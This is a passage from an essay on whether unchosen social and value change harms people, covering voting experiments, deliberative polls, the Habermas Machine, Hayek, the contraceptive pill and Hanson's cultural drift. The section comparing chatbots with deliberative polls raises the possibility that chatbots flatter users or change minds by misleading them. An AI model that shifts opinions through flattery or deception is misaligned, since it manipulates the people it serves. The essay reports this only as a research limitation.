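|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% |
| All students | 72% | 50% |

The fine's supporters cooperated more when the group had chosen it, by 24 percentage points. Opponents at first behaved the same whether or not the group had chosen the fine. In some later rounds they too cooperated more under a chosen fine, partly because they kept meeting cooperative supporters.

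Students also learn from a successful vote that others in the group want cooperation, which could explain the effect even if people attach no special value to voting. The researchers therefore ran further sessions with 148 students, in which the computer usually ignored the votes but showed students roughly how they had gone. When the computer imposed the fine, supporters who knew that at least two of the four members had voted for it cooperated 62.5 per cent of the time, still well below 82 per cent. The researchers estimate that information accounts for only about a fifth of the effect.

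*The Democracy Effect*, a follow-up using a different statistical method, confirms the effect in the original data but reports none in another experiment, where people did real work and nobody's pay depended on anyone else's effort. Perhaps voting mainly helps people coordinate, and does little when they have nothing to coordinate. The original experiment fits this idea. When a group kept the old rules, 17.5 per cent cooperated in the next round if the group's vote had decided this, and 15 per cent if the computer had.

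This is evidence that giving people a say can improve results. Students who had chosen their fine cooperated more, and two cooperators earn more than two defectors. Similarly, a town that had voted for home working might have started its lunches sooner, because everyone would have known that their neighbours meant to stay at home. That is a good reason to hold votes, but it isn't evidence that having no say is a harm even when the results are equal, because the same rule produced different results depending on whether the students had chosen it.

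The students also never discussed the fine, so the experiment tests voting rather than deliberation. All of them voted, including those whose votes the computer then ignored, whereas nobody in the drifting town voted. People may cooperate less after a computer ignores their vote than they would if nobody had asked them. Dal Bó and colleagues think their results may apply to villages and workplaces, but say it is unclear how far they apply to a state or nation.

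### Paying to stay in control

A vote gives each person only a share in a decision. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured how much people will give up to make a decision alone. They paired a "principal", who started with the right to run a project, with an "agent" who might take it over. Whoever ran the project chose between a version better for the principal and one better for the agent, and decided how much to spend on effort to raise the chance of success.

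The principal named the least effort she would accept from the agent. If the agent had privately planned at least that much, he took control of the project; otherwise, she kept it. Because her best strategy was to name the level at which she would be equally content either way, her answer identifies two gambles she regards as equally good: running the project herself and letting the agent run it with exactly that much effort.

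Later, the researchers showed her the same two gambles as plain lotteries, without mentioning the project, and measured the certain sum she considered equal to each. Suppose she valued her own gamble at 100 points and the agent's at 117. She had treated them as equal when her own came with control, so control must have been worth 17 points to her. This method accounts for her attitude to risk and any concern about what the agent earns, because both also affect how she values the plain lotteries.

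On average, the 69 principals valued the agent's gamble 16.7 per cent more than their own, and 83 per cent of them valued it more. The difference appeared in all ten versions of the game and grew with the stakes. Of all the experiments on consultation, this one comes closest to separating the value of deciding from the value of the result. It also puts a monetary value on deciding. Someone who would give up 17 per cent of her earnings to keep control would presumably hand it over for a gain of 30 per cent. This fits the modest claim that unchosen change is a harm in one respect, and counts against the claim that it always leaves people worse off overall.

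Having one vote in a town is very different from running a project alone, though. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) reports experiments in France and Japan that tried to separate three motives for wanting control: independence from other people, power, and self-reliance. Subjects in both countries valued control, but only self-reliance had a significant effect. If people mainly like relying on themselves, then a household in the drifting town that chose its own video equipment got what it wanted, while an outvoted resident of the debating town did not. The experiments could therefore be evidence for leaving people to make their own purchases as easily as for holding town meetings.

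The principals also held the right to decide from the start and paid to keep it, while the drifting town's residents had no such right over their neighbours' habits. What people will pay for control beforehand is an uncertain guide to how much better off it makes them, because people pay for many things that turn out to do them no good.

### Happiness in the Swiss cantons

Switzerland's 26 cantons offer a test outside the laboratory because they differ in how easily citizens can propose a law or force a popular vote on one. In *Happiness, Economy and Institutions*, Frey and Stutzer (2000) used a survey of about 6,000 residents and found that people were more satisfied with their lives where direct democracy was stronger. They suggested this could be because governments in those cantons adopt policies closer to what voters want, or because people benefit from taking part in a decision whatever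 its result, which economists call procedural utility.

To separate the explanations, Frey and Stutzer (2001), in *Beyond Bentham*, compared Swiss citizens with foreigners, who live under the same cantonal policies but cannot vote on them. Suppose that, on a ten-point scale, citizens in strongly democratic cantons are 0.4 points happier than citizens elsewhere, and foreigners there are 0.2 points happier than foreigners elsewhere. The foreigners' 0.2 must come from better policies or something else about the canton. If citizens benefit equally from those things, their other 0.2 comes from being able to vote. Frey and Stutzer made this kind of comparison and concluded that participation rights provide procedural utility.

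The method is clever, but it assumes that the same policies are equally good for both groups. Citizens presumably vote for policies that suit them, and if so, some of their extra satisfaction comes from the results.

A more basic problem is that the cantons differ in language and culture as well as in their constitutions. Direct democracy tends to be stronger in German-speaking cantons than in French-speaking ones. If German and French speakers also answer questions about happiness differently, that difference will look like an effect of voting. *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited* (Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues, 2008) repeated the analysis with newer data and took account of language and religion. It found no robust relationship between direct democracy and life satisfaction after controlling for language.

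Controlling for language could hide a real effect of direct democracy if the two are so closely correlated that their effects are hard to separate. But a later analysis of all 26 cantons, *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?*, also reports no substantive effect on happiness. It reports some evidence that people who use their democratic rights are more satisfied with how democracy works, but this satisfaction had little to do with how satisfied they were with life.

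The Swiss evidence gives little support to the idea that people feel worse when they don't have a vote. It doesn't rule the idea out, because the surveys compared people with stronger and weaker standing rights and didn't test how people felt about being left out of a particular decision. Most popular votes are on much duller matters than the end of commuting in a town, and a person who barely notices missing those votes might still resent having no say in that change.

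### Deliberative polls

Residents of the drifting town might not care about a debate and still have ended up somewhere different because they never held one. To find out, we would need to know where a debate would have led them. The American political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s to try to find out what people would think after such a debate.

Organisers first survey a random sample of the population on a set of proposals. They then give participants balanced briefing materials, put them into small groups for structured discussion, and let them question experts who disagree with one another. Afterwards they survey the same people again. The change in their answers is meant to indicate how opinion in the whole population would change if everyone had the time and information to think the proposals through.

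A deliberative poll is about as close as anyone has come to observing what people would welcome on reflection. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reports that participants' average opinions often change substantially and that participants learn more about the issues. Supporters of opposing parties can move closer together on complicated policy questions, but this is less likely when a question has become tied to people's identity.

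The result still depends on who writes the briefing and which questions the organisers ask. It also reflects the values participants bring, so a sample of commuters who deliberated before the video equipment arrived could not have shown what they would think after fifteen years at home.

### Comparing chatbots with the polls

Hewitt and colleagues used earlier deliberative polls to judge how chatbots influence people. They took 65 proposals from four polls held in the United States between 2019 and 2023, on subjects including taxes, energy, voting rules and the behaviour of chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans online and asked each for their opinion of the proposals on one topic, before and after a conversation with one of six AI models available in 2025, such as GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters, chosen at random, discussed their topic with the chatbot, and the rest talked to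 it about travel.

The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade anyone. Conversations about the proposals lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44 per cent of the people who had them said their views had changed. Average shifts in opinion correlated with those in the earlier polls, for the proposals about American politics (p = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (p = 0.01). There was no such correlation among people who had talked about travel, so merely using a chatbot, or answering the same questions twice, does not explain the result.

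A correlation here means that proposals which gained more support in the polls also tended to gain more in the conversations. It doesn't by itself show that the shifts were equally large, or even that opinion on a given proposal moved the same way. If three proposals gained 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2 points in a poll but lost 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 points after the conversations, the correlation would be perfect even though opinion on every proposal moved in opposite directions. Hewitt and colleagues describe the chatbots as influencing opinion in the same general direction as the polls. A town that used chatbots in place of a meeting could still reach a different decision on its particular question.

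Opinions also did not become less spread out or less partisan, although they had in the polls. Hewitt and colleagues rated all opinions on a scale from 0 to 10. They measured spread by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical person is from the average, and the partisan gap by the difference between the average opinions of Democrats and Republicans.

| | Change in deliberative polls | Change after chatbot conversations |
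|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinion | −0.13 | about +0.1 |
| Gap between the parties | −0.31 | +0.03 |

Spread increased after the conversations, but not clearly more than it did among people who had talked about travel (p = 0.07), so chatbots may not have driven people apart. But there is no sign that they brought people together. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may tell users what they want to hear more often than a stranger with opposing politics would. They did not test this explanation.

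The difference matters for the comparison between the towns. People who talked to a chatbot weighed reasons, and on average their views changed somewhat as they would have in a deliberative poll, but they seem to have missed the effect of talking to one another. A society could therefore reach much the same average opinion through private conversations with machines but be more divided about it. That division probably matters more if people must then run a council together than if they only have to decide what equipment to buy.

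### A standard that takes no side

People who disagree about which way a chatbot should move opinion on wealth taxes may still agree that balanced information and discussion with people who think differently are a fair way to change someone's mind. Hewitt and colleagues call their benchmark procedural for this reason. They argue that deliberative polling does not systematically serve one party, that its participants learn relevant facts, and that it respects their autonomy because they change their minds for reasons they recognise.

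The benchmark compares the average change in opinion on each proposal among the chatbot's users with the change among the poll's participants, but it doesn't measure how the chatbot changes minds. A chatbot that produced the same changes by flattering or misleading people would score well. Hewitt and colleagues accept that similar shifts may have different causes, and do not recommend training models to match the polls.

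A good match should only partly reassure someone who holds the direction-neutral claim. On that claim, the drifting town's residents were harmed even though they ended up with exactly the same way of life as the debating town. A match is reassuring mainly because it suggests that people would approve of the result on reflection. The process in the benchmark's name provides a useful way to judge results without first agreeing on which are good, but the benchmark still compares results.

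Hewitt and colleagues also list limits to using the polls as a standard. Experts have to choose what goes into the briefing, and no choice is completely unbiased. The idea that this kind of discussion is the right way to form opinions comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the participants were American. The polls also go out of date, and the researchers left out immigration and other subjects where the facts had changed too much. A chatbot might also sometimes inform people better than the organisers of a poll did. The benchmark would then mark the chatbot down for an improvement, so the researchers recommend looking closely at any large disagreement before deciding whether the chatbot or the poll is wrong.

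### Agreement by machine

Some researchers have tried to build AI into deliberation. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, described a system they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher. Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a political question. The system drafts statements that it predicts the whole group will endorse, the members rate and criticise them, and the system produces a revised version. According to Wichers, in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, more than 5,700 people took part, on subjects including Brexit, immigration and climate change. Participants preferred the machine's statements to ones written by people, and the views of group members moved closer together.

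Henrik Skaug Sætra, who works on the ethics of technology, denies that this is deliberation. In *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM), he imagines people sitting in separate pods and making policy by exchanging text with a machine. They never face anyone who disagrees with them, and he thinks people come to understand one another's values through the awkwardness of such encounters. He accepts the study's statistics but notes that it did not measure whether participants came to respect or trust one another more. He also worries that people who regard a machine as neutral will examine its statements less critically.

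Wichers objects to the system's goal. The designers built it to produce a statement everyone could endorse and then counted convergence as success, which in her view assumes that the purpose of democracy is agreement. Liberty and equality can conflict, and a democracy lets the losing side keep arguing and try again. The participants also didn't choose the questions. A language model generated them, and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive remarks.

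She prefers the chatbot that a new Japanese party, Team Mirai, used before an election. The chatbot answered more than 38,000 questions and collected over 6,000 suggestions, but the party still had to decide which concerns to represent, and voters could reject its choices. The contrast is fair, but it depends more on how a machine is used than on which machine it is. A group could also read the Habermas Machine's statement and then argue about it. Wichers' objection becomes serious if a government treats the statement as the public's decision.

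Whether the procedure counts as deliberation depends partly on the definition. Participants weighed reasons and learned other people's opinions, though only through the machine's summary. That is more collective weighing than the drifting town did, because its households never learned what their neighbours thought about the change. But the procedure falls short of the public argument among equals that deliberative democrats want, since participants could not answer each other directly.

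*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about how much the direct exchange matters. In the study, 1,173 Americans discussed a disputed policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, in groups of three. Beforehand, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasons and how an opponent might think. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. The chatbot groups' discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher in quality than those of the video groups, and 0.27 higher than those of the writing groups. An AI model scored the discussions on criteria such as how well people justified their claims and whether they respected counterarguments, and humans checked a sample.

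More surprisingly, people who had talked to the chatbot changed their opinions during that reflection, before meeting the group, while people in the other conditions changed theirs after the group discussion. Li and colleagues also cite research on citizens' juries in which participants' views shifted more while they were gathering information and thinking than while they were formally deliberating. So some of organised deliberation's effect on opinions may not require other people. But participants could answer one another only in the later discussion, which the chatbot improved but did not replace.

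Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, recommend using language models to support public deliberation while keeping them out of formal decisions. Deliberative polls rarely involve more than a few hundred people, because they need venues, facilitators and pay for participants. Language models can help very large numbers of people to reflect, and can also summarise their contributions and keep discussion civil. But they also warn that summaries often underrepresent minority views. In a town's debate about home working, a summary might underrepresent the few café owners by the station, who had the most to lose.

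### From a measured effect to a harm

The theory of well-being determines which of these findings could be evidence of a harm. If well-being is getting what one wants, the best evidence is the principals' willingness to pay for control, though it concerns only people who want a say. If well-being is pleasant experience, the Swiss surveys are more relevant, and they found little. The students' cooperation is evidence of how people behave under a rule, and the chatbots' resemblance to deliberative polls is evidence of how opinions change, but neither shows whether those people lost anything when the results were equally good.

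If self-government is instead good for people whether or not they want it, neither happiness surveys nor what people pay in laboratory experiments could settle whether unchosen change is a harm whichever way it goes. Defending that claim would require an argument about what a good life contains.

An experiment could still help with the narrower question of whether people feel the loss. Researchers might find a hundred towns that were about to get the same equipment and ask half of them, picked at random, to debate it and vote. The votes would have to be binding, or they wouldn't give anyone a say, so some towns would refuse the equipment. The towns that accepted it would have more supporters than the towns that never voted, which would make comparing the two groups unfair. Dal Bó and colleagues avoided this problem by letting everyone vote and then ignoring some of the results at random,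 but it is hard to imagine many towns agreeing to that.

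## The case for undesigned change

If fifty towns held binding votes on the video equipment, some would refuse it. Their residents would keep the train and never find out whether they would have preferred lunch with the neighbours. Defenders of undesigned change think such losses are common and easy to overlook, because people don't miss a way of life they never had. They also think much of what people value in their own societies came about without anybody choosing it.

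### Institutions that nobody planned

Adam Ferguson's *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767) is an early statement of this view. People try to remove an inconvenience or gain some nearby advantage, he wrote, and arrive at ends they could not have imagined. The first person to claim a field and plan to leave it to his heirs did not realise he was laying the foundation of civil law. Nations stumble on institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". Ferguson distrusted stories about great founders such as Romulus. He thought these men had probably led people already inclined the same way, and that later writers mistook the result for a plan.

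He did not think unplanned institutions were always good. He added that the first person to follow a leader did not see that he was setting an example of permanent subordination, which greedy and arrogant men would use against him. So we cannot tell whether an institution is good from the fact that nobody designed it.

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, gave a reason to expect good results from undesigned change fairly often. The facts that matter to an economy are scattered among millions of people, who each know a little about their own circumstances, and no single mind could collect them all. Hayek's example is tin. If a source of tin dries up, the price of tin rises, and people who have never heard of the shortage start using less. Hayek wrote that the argument about economic planning is therefore about whether one authority should plan for everyone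 or many individuals should plan for themselves. In the drifting town, each household knew whether it had a spare bedroom and how much it hated the train, and a meeting would have brought out only part of that knowledge.

But prices carry some kinds of information much better than others. The price of the video equipment reflected what it cost to make and what buyers would pay, but not the value of lunch with the neighbours. In the railway example, 90 of the 100 commuters ended up worse off, and they learned this from the rising fare only after others had already left. Hayek's argument is strongest when a purchase affects only the buyer.

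Hayek's other argument, in *The Constitution of Liberty*, is that progress cannot be planned because it consists in finding out what nobody yet knows. People who can afford a new thing early, usually the rich, try it out at their own expense, and everyone else learns from their mistakes. Mercatus Center's *Defending Innovation Against Attacks From All Sides*, a work of advocacy from an American free-market institute, draws the policy conclusion that rules requiring permission in advance do great damage because progress is impossible without trial and error. An assembly can vote only on options that somebody has thought of, and lunch was not the reason anyone bought video equipment. But trial is compatible with debate, since the debating town tried the equipment on a few streets before it voted.

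In *The Common Sense of Progress*, a chapter of the same book, Hayek (1960) admitted that progress is "an involuntary affair" for most people, that it takes away things dear to them, and that for some it may be sheer tragedy. He thought that if a majority had to approve every change, it would probably block so many that progress stopped, which would deprive the majority of most of what it wanted. He knew of no case in which a majority had deliberately voted for sacrifices as large as those a market society makes for a better future.

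Sweden's change to driving on the right is a small example in his favour. In a 1955 referendum, about 83 per cent of voters chose to keep driving on the left, but parliament approved the change anyway eight years later. Graubünden's voters did eventually allow cars, but by then they could see how the rest of Europe had fared with them.

Hayek also had an answer for people whose way of life is disappearing. Peasants in remote mountain valleys cherish their customs and resent the encroachment of industry. But earlier innovators created those customs by fencing off land, and the nomads who had grazed their animals there probably complained just as much. If the nomads had been able to veto the change, there would have been no peasant way of life to preserve. The nomads may still have lost something, but their example makes it hard to assume that existing arrangements need no justification.

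Collective control also has victims, and they may be hard to identify. Econlib (2017) quotes Hayek's remark that the importance of a freedom doesn't depend on how many people want to use it, and applies it to a developer in coastal California who struggles to get permission to build. The people who would have lived in the houses don't attend the planning meeting, and most never learn that they lost anything.

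Hayek's case has a gap, however. He thought people's wishes change so much along the way that calling the new state of affairs better than the old one may have no definite meaning. He said this did not matter, because what counts is striving successfully for whatever seems attainable at the time. Someone who enjoys striving may agree, but a person who has lost her livelihood to progress wants to know what was gained in exchange. On this view, Hayek could not tell her that the people who came after her were better off.

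### When competition leaves no time for correction

Trial and error works only if people can recognise an error and reverse it. Suppose a community needs 20 years to discover what is wrong with a new practice and another 20 to abandon it. If practices of this importance arrive once a century, the community lives with each mistake for 40 years of that century. If they arrive every 20 years, each one comes before the community has abandoned the last, so it is always living with mistakes it hasn't corrected.

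Competition makes going back harder still. Suppose two communities have economies of equal size, and one gives up the practice while the other keeps it and grows 2 percentage points a year faster as a result. After 40 years, the second economy will be about 2.2 times as large as the first. If the two are rivals, the community that gave up the practice may not survive, even with better customs.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Assadi describes an "evolutionary future" in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the rise of agriculture. Skeletons suggest that many early farmers were shorter and sicker than the foragers before them. But farming feeds far more people on the same land, so a band that disliked farming could not easily go back to foraging among farmers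 who outnumbered it. Farming won out because it supported more people, and how well they lived had little effect on the outcome.

Assadi thinks that a world government, strong coordination between countries, or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers could each in principle stop such pressures. Defensive advantage would interest a follower of Hayek most, because it would let communities go on experimenting without agreeing on anything. The Amish can reject machines partly because a large modern state protects them from anyone who would take their farms.

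Deliberation within one community would not have been enough. If a band of foragers had debated farming and voted against it, neighboring farmers would still have displaced them, because the foragers had no way to make their rivals abide by the decision.

In a passage reprinted in Mises Canada's *Why I Am Not a Conservative Part 2*, Hayek accepts that there is a strong case for changing institutions and public policy slowly, but he objects to conservatives who use government power to hold back change in general. That distinction is hard to apply to a technology that changes institutions without anyone amending a law.

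### Who would have vetoed the pill

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first contraceptive pill in 1960 after examining whether it was safe and effective. Neither the FDA nor any other public body examined how the pill would affect marriage or law schools before doctors began prescribing it.

In *The Power of the Pill* (2002), Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz studied how the contraceptive pill affected American women with college degrees. Married women took up the pill quickly, but most unmarried women under 21 could not legally get it without a parent's consent until their states lowered the age of majority or gave minors more rights over their medical care, mostly between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s. States made these changes largely for reasons other than contraception, such as the argument that men old enough to fight in Vietnam were old enough to vote. Goldin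 and Katz could therefore compare women of the same age in states that changed their laws at different times.

Goldin and Katz found that earlier access to the pill was associated with later marriage and with more women in professions that require long training. Nearly half of the female graduates born in 1950 married before 23, compared with under 30 per cent of those born in 1957. Women's share of first-year law students rose from about 10 per cent in 1970 to 36 per cent in 1980.

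Goldin and Katz describe two ways the pill could have caused this. First, a woman who began a long degree no longer had to choose between giving up sex and risking a pregnancy that would end her studies. No individual chose the second effect. When many women put off marriage, more men were still single at 28, so a woman who waited until she had qualified was less likely to find that the men she would have liked to marry already had wives. This is the railway example in reverse, because each woman who delayed marriage made delay easier for the others.

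Other economists dispute how much of the change the pill caused. Caitlin Myers (2017), in *The Power of Abortion Policy*, re-examined the state laws and concluded that legal abortion did far more than the pill to let young women postpone marriage and motherhood. Her study did not directly test the results on careers. The women's movement and new laws against discrimination arrived in the same years, so the pill does not deserve credit for the whole rise in female law students. The pill probably helped, though, and many of the women would have been sorry to do without it.

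If the pill had needed public approval for its social effects, someone would have had the power to block it. Massachusetts voters had already rejected a much milder proposal, in 1942 and again in 1948, to let doctors give married women contraceptive advice to protect their health. In Connecticut it was a crime even for married couples to use contraceptives until the Supreme Court struck down the law in 1965. In 1961 women held about 20 of the 537 seats in Congress. By then a national majority might well have approved the pill for wives. It is much less likely to have approved it for the unmarried 19-year-old students Goldin and Katz studied, who were too young to vote in most states.

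Delaying access to the pill would have harmed women, because getting it at 30 doesn't make up for needing it and not having it at 20. About 1.8 million American women turned 20 each year around 1970, so a ten-year delay would have affected some 18 million of them, though only a minority wanted to be lawyers or doctors. Japan did not approve the low-dose pill for contraception until 1999.

However, the change left some women worse off. *An Analysis of Out-of-Wedlock Childbearing in the United States* (Akerlof, Yellen and Katz, 1996) argues that contraception and abortion weakened an old custom under which a man married a woman he had made pregnant. Once many women could avoid having a child, men felt less obliged to promise marriage, and women who did not want an abortion or would not use contraception lost that protection. In a public debate, people might have noticed this loss and offered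 these women something in return, such as better-enforced child support. Letting them block the change would have protected them at the expense of everyone who gained from it.

A defender of deliberation can fairly say that few people propose such a veto. Debate can also come later, as it did in 1970, when a Senate committee held hearings on the pill's side effects. Early pills contained far more hormone than later ones and sometimes caused dangerous blood clots. The hearings led the FDA to require a printed warning for patients. They also showed a weakness in public deliberation. The committee called experts, nearly all of them men, but no woman who had suffered from the pill, and women in the audience stood up and shouted questions.

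### Faults of actual deliberation

In *Against Deliberation*, Lynn Sanders (1997) argues that this kind of exclusion is normal. People in a discussion listen more to those who seem calm, educated and used to giving reasons, who tend to be people who already have power. She cites research on American juries, in which men and people of higher status talked more and were more likely to become foreman. This happened even though every juror has the same vote, so formal equality does not prevent it.

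Later experiments support her in part, but they show that the fault depends on a group's decision rule. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker (2012) put people into groups of five to decide how to distribute money. Outnumbered women spoke much less than their share when the group decided by majority rule, but the gap disappeared when the decision had to be unanimous.

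Discussion can also make people more extreme. Cass Sunstein (2002), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, describes how groups tend to move further in the direction they already lean. Members hear more arguments for that side, and they want to seem at least as committed as everyone else. David Schkade, Sunstein and Reid Hastie (2007) tested this in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* They had about 60 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for gay couples with others from their own city. The Boulder groups moved left and most of the Colorado Springs groups moved right, even when people gave their opinions privately, and disagreement within the groups shrank.

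More thinking can also make people's views worse before it makes them better. *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, accepts that unlimited investigation might reach the truth but points out that a limited amount may still lead away from it. Its author thought at 15 that minimum wages obviously helped the poor, and at 20, after some introductory economics, that they obviously hurt them. Two winters of meetings might likewise leave a town with worse views than it started with. *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics*, a chapter on how people argue, also raises the possibility that even sound moral arguments persuade no one. If so, a society that required argument before its values could change would mostly keep the values it had.

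A public vote can favour the status quo even when no voter is biased, as *Resistance to Reform* (Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik, 1991) showed. Suppose a change would make 60 residents of a town £5 a day better off each and the other 40 £4 a day worse off. Forty of the winners know they will win. The remaining 60 residents know only that a third of them will win and the rest will lose, so each expects to lose £1 a day on average.

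| Residents | Effect on each | Vote before the change | Vote after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 who know they will gain | +£5 | Yes | Keep it |
| 20 who will gain but don't know it | +£5 | No | Keep it |
| 40 who will lose but don't know it | −£4 | No | Undo it |

The town votes the change down by 60 to 40. If it had drifted into the same change, it would have voted by 60 to 40 to keep it, and residents as a whole would have been £140 a day better off. A trial period would not help, because the uncertain residents foresee that it would end in a vote to keep the change, and they expect to lose if it does. So majorities can block changes they would later be glad of, as Hayek suspected, even when people are neither timid nor confused.

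The example also suggests a reply to him. If each winner paid £2.67 a day, the town could compensate every loser in full, and the uncertain residents would then have a reason to vote yes. Drift would also produce the £140, but it would leave 40 people worse off with nobody to ask for compensation. So the best outcome in this example comes from a debate that can settle who pays.

Defenders also have answers to the other criticisms. The Colorado groups consisted of people who largely agreed, and they had no balanced briefing or trained moderator. In deliberative polls, which include people with differing views and provide both, opinions became less spread out. Sanders wanted people to give testimony about their own lives without having to present it as an argument for the common good. She did not recommend leaving change undirected. A café owner who speaks badly at a meeting still has more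 influence there than in a market where her neighbours stop coming to her café.

Most of these faults concern the results of deliberation, so someone who thinks having no say is itself a loss can admit them all. Sanders' criticism challenges that view more directly. If the benefit is taking part in decisions about a shared life, people whom nobody listens to get little of that benefit from a public debate. In that respect, they may be hardly better off than residents of a town that held no debate.

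### Preventing values from changing

Ammann, who judges the legitimacy of value change by how far people direct the process themselves, also thinks that preventing such change can be a harm. A society that stopped people from taking up pursuits that might change what they care about would be a kind of tyranny, even if it left their present wishes alone. Somebody who wants to be free to outgrow her own values has reason to want the same freedom for others. As Mill argued, people should keep room to change their minds, because they have so often been wrong about right and wrong.

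People can lose chances to discover what they care about even when nobody forbids anything. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of value collapse, in which people express a value as an explicit measure and then stop noticing whatever the measure leaves out. Once a school has grades, for example, students and teachers focus on what earns them. They may give less attention to curiosity, which leaves them fewer chances to learn that they were neglecting something they cared about. Ammann expects AI to strengthen this effect. An employer who reads applications herself may come across an unusual candidate and realise that she wants something different from what she advertised. An AI system that sorts applications by the advertised criteria would not show her that candidate.

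A technology can keep people's values from changing without anyone deciding that it should. The recommender that Carroll and colleagues trained to avoid shifting preferences would score well on its own measure if it showed a woman gardening videos for the rest of her life, even though she might have come to love something else. If unchosen change is a harm because nobody weighed it, this unchosen lack of change seems to be a harm for the same reason.

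Any rule against unchosen change favors existing values, even though it appears neutral because it asks only that people debate changes first. It leaves existing values in force until a debate takes place, and people acquired most of those values without debate. If the Indian villages that cable television reached had been required to approve changes in advance, the belief that husbands may beat their wives would have remained in force until the village agreed to reconsider it, and husbands would have had a large say in when that happened.

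A defender could limit the rule to products that firms sell to millions of people, leaving individuals free to pursue whatever they like. This is difficult because individuals' own plans can depend on those products, as a young woman's plan to become a surgeon depended on the pill.

Ammann's argument does not justify drift in general either. It protects changes that people direct for themselves, and many residents of the drifting town did not direct theirs. A defender of the direction-neutral claim can consistently accept that both blocking legitimate change and drifting harm people, as long as each is a harm in one respect. The defender then has to weigh the two harms in each case, and can no longer treat forbidding the change as the safe choice.

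### Hanson and cultural drift

Robin Hanson, who thinks that nobody rules the world, disagrees with both sides. He believes unchosen change served humanity well for most of its history but has become dangerous in the last two centuries or so, and that a lack of debate has little to do with why. His list of essays, *My Culture Posts*, begins with a warning from April 2024, and he was still developing the idea in September 2026 in *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift*. *Our Big Oops*, from February 2025, gives a short version.

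The argument begins with the idea that humans outdid other animals because they are unusually good at copying one another's behaviour. Natural selection then favoured groups that copied useful things. Nobody needed to understand why a custom worked, because groups with bad customs shrank or disappeared and their neighbours replaced them.

Hanson compares cultural evolution to driving a car, which stays on the road only if the driver can see and steer well enough for the speed and the bends. Cultural evolution needs enough variety among cultures, and enough pressure on the ones that do badly, to keep up with changes in the environment and random changes in the culture itself. He thinks conditions were good three hundred years ago, when there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures that changed reluctantly, the world around them changed slowly, and cultures that made mistakes soon suffered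 for them through famine, war and disease.

He thinks selection still works very well for things that individuals or firms can vary by themselves, such as tools and business methods. But he worries about norms that people hold in place by expecting one another to conform, such as when to marry and how many children to have. Nations absorbed peasant cultures, and a single worldwide elite culture has since absorbed much of national culture. Because of peace and wealth, cultures hardly ever die. Meanwhile, the world economy doubles in under 20 years, and widely admired activists push for large changes in norms for reasons unrelated to survival.

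Variety matters because when one culture fails, others can take its place. Suppose, using invented figures, that each culture has a 5 per cent chance per century of adopting a ruinous norm. Among 1,000 separate cultures, about 50 would fail in a century, and their neighbours would resettle the land. A single world culture would have a 5 per cent chance of ruin in one century and about a 40 per cent chance over ten, with no neighbours to take over if it failed.

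Hanson's main evidence is falling birth rates. If current trends continue, he expects the world's population and economy to peak and decline, and innovation to stop. He thinks small, insular religious groups with many children, such as the Amish, would then take over within a few centuries. There are roughly 400,000 Amish today, and if their population doubled every 20 years, it would reach about 13 billion in 300 years. This assumes that for 15 generations almost none of their children leave or choose smaller families, and hardly any trend in human behaviour has lasted that long.

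The debating town would not reassure Hanson. Activists argue about norms constantly, and a population could debate its customs well and still vote for ones under which it dies out. He thinks customs need to be tested by whether the societies that hold them survive, which a vote doesn't do.

One objection is that it isn't clear from whose point of view this is bad. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* points out that if the Amish replace everyone else, selection is working as it should. The losses Hanson mentions, such as less innovation and less liberal societies, are losses by the standards of the culture he calls maladaptive. Hanson replied in the comments that this is his point. People have reason to preserve their culture if things they value would vanish with it, just as Romans who loved Rome had reason to prevent its fall. That answer makes sense, but it means adaptation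 matters only as a way to preserve what people already value, and an adaptive custom could still be cruel.

*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, by a writer who interviewed Hanson, is largely sympathetic to him but doubts his forecast about innovation. The forecast relies partly on a model by the economist Charles Jones, who says that his results "are not a forecast". The anthropologist Robert Boyd thinks that universities and laboratories have made discovery depend much less on population size, though Hanson believes Boyd has overlooked the relevant economics. Hanson accepts that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going if it arrived in time, but the interviewer thinks he is too pessimistic about that.

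Selection among cultures may also never have done as much as Hanson supposes. Lewens argues in *Cultural Selection* that cultural selection is not necessary to explain how practices come to fit their circumstances. People also improve what they copy and notice when something is going wrong. To the extent that they do, a society can correct a bad norm before it destroys the society, for example through public argument.

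Hanson admits that his possible remedies are unattractive. Breaking the world into isolated cultures would slow innovation, and bringing back poverty and war would be horrible. He has come to prefer deliberate steering, by governments or by profit-making organisations that people would reward for keeping their culture adaptive. He recognises that most people do not want this. Steering would also require them to decide together what their culture should be for, so his remedy for a problem he blames on weak selection depends on a collective choice.

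The contraceptive pill shows how far Hanson's standard is from the others. It let women have fewer children, and Hanson counts low fertility as the clearest sign that a culture has gone wrong. Someone who judges the pill's effect by what the women wanted would call it one of the best changes of the century.

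## Irreversible change and the long-term future

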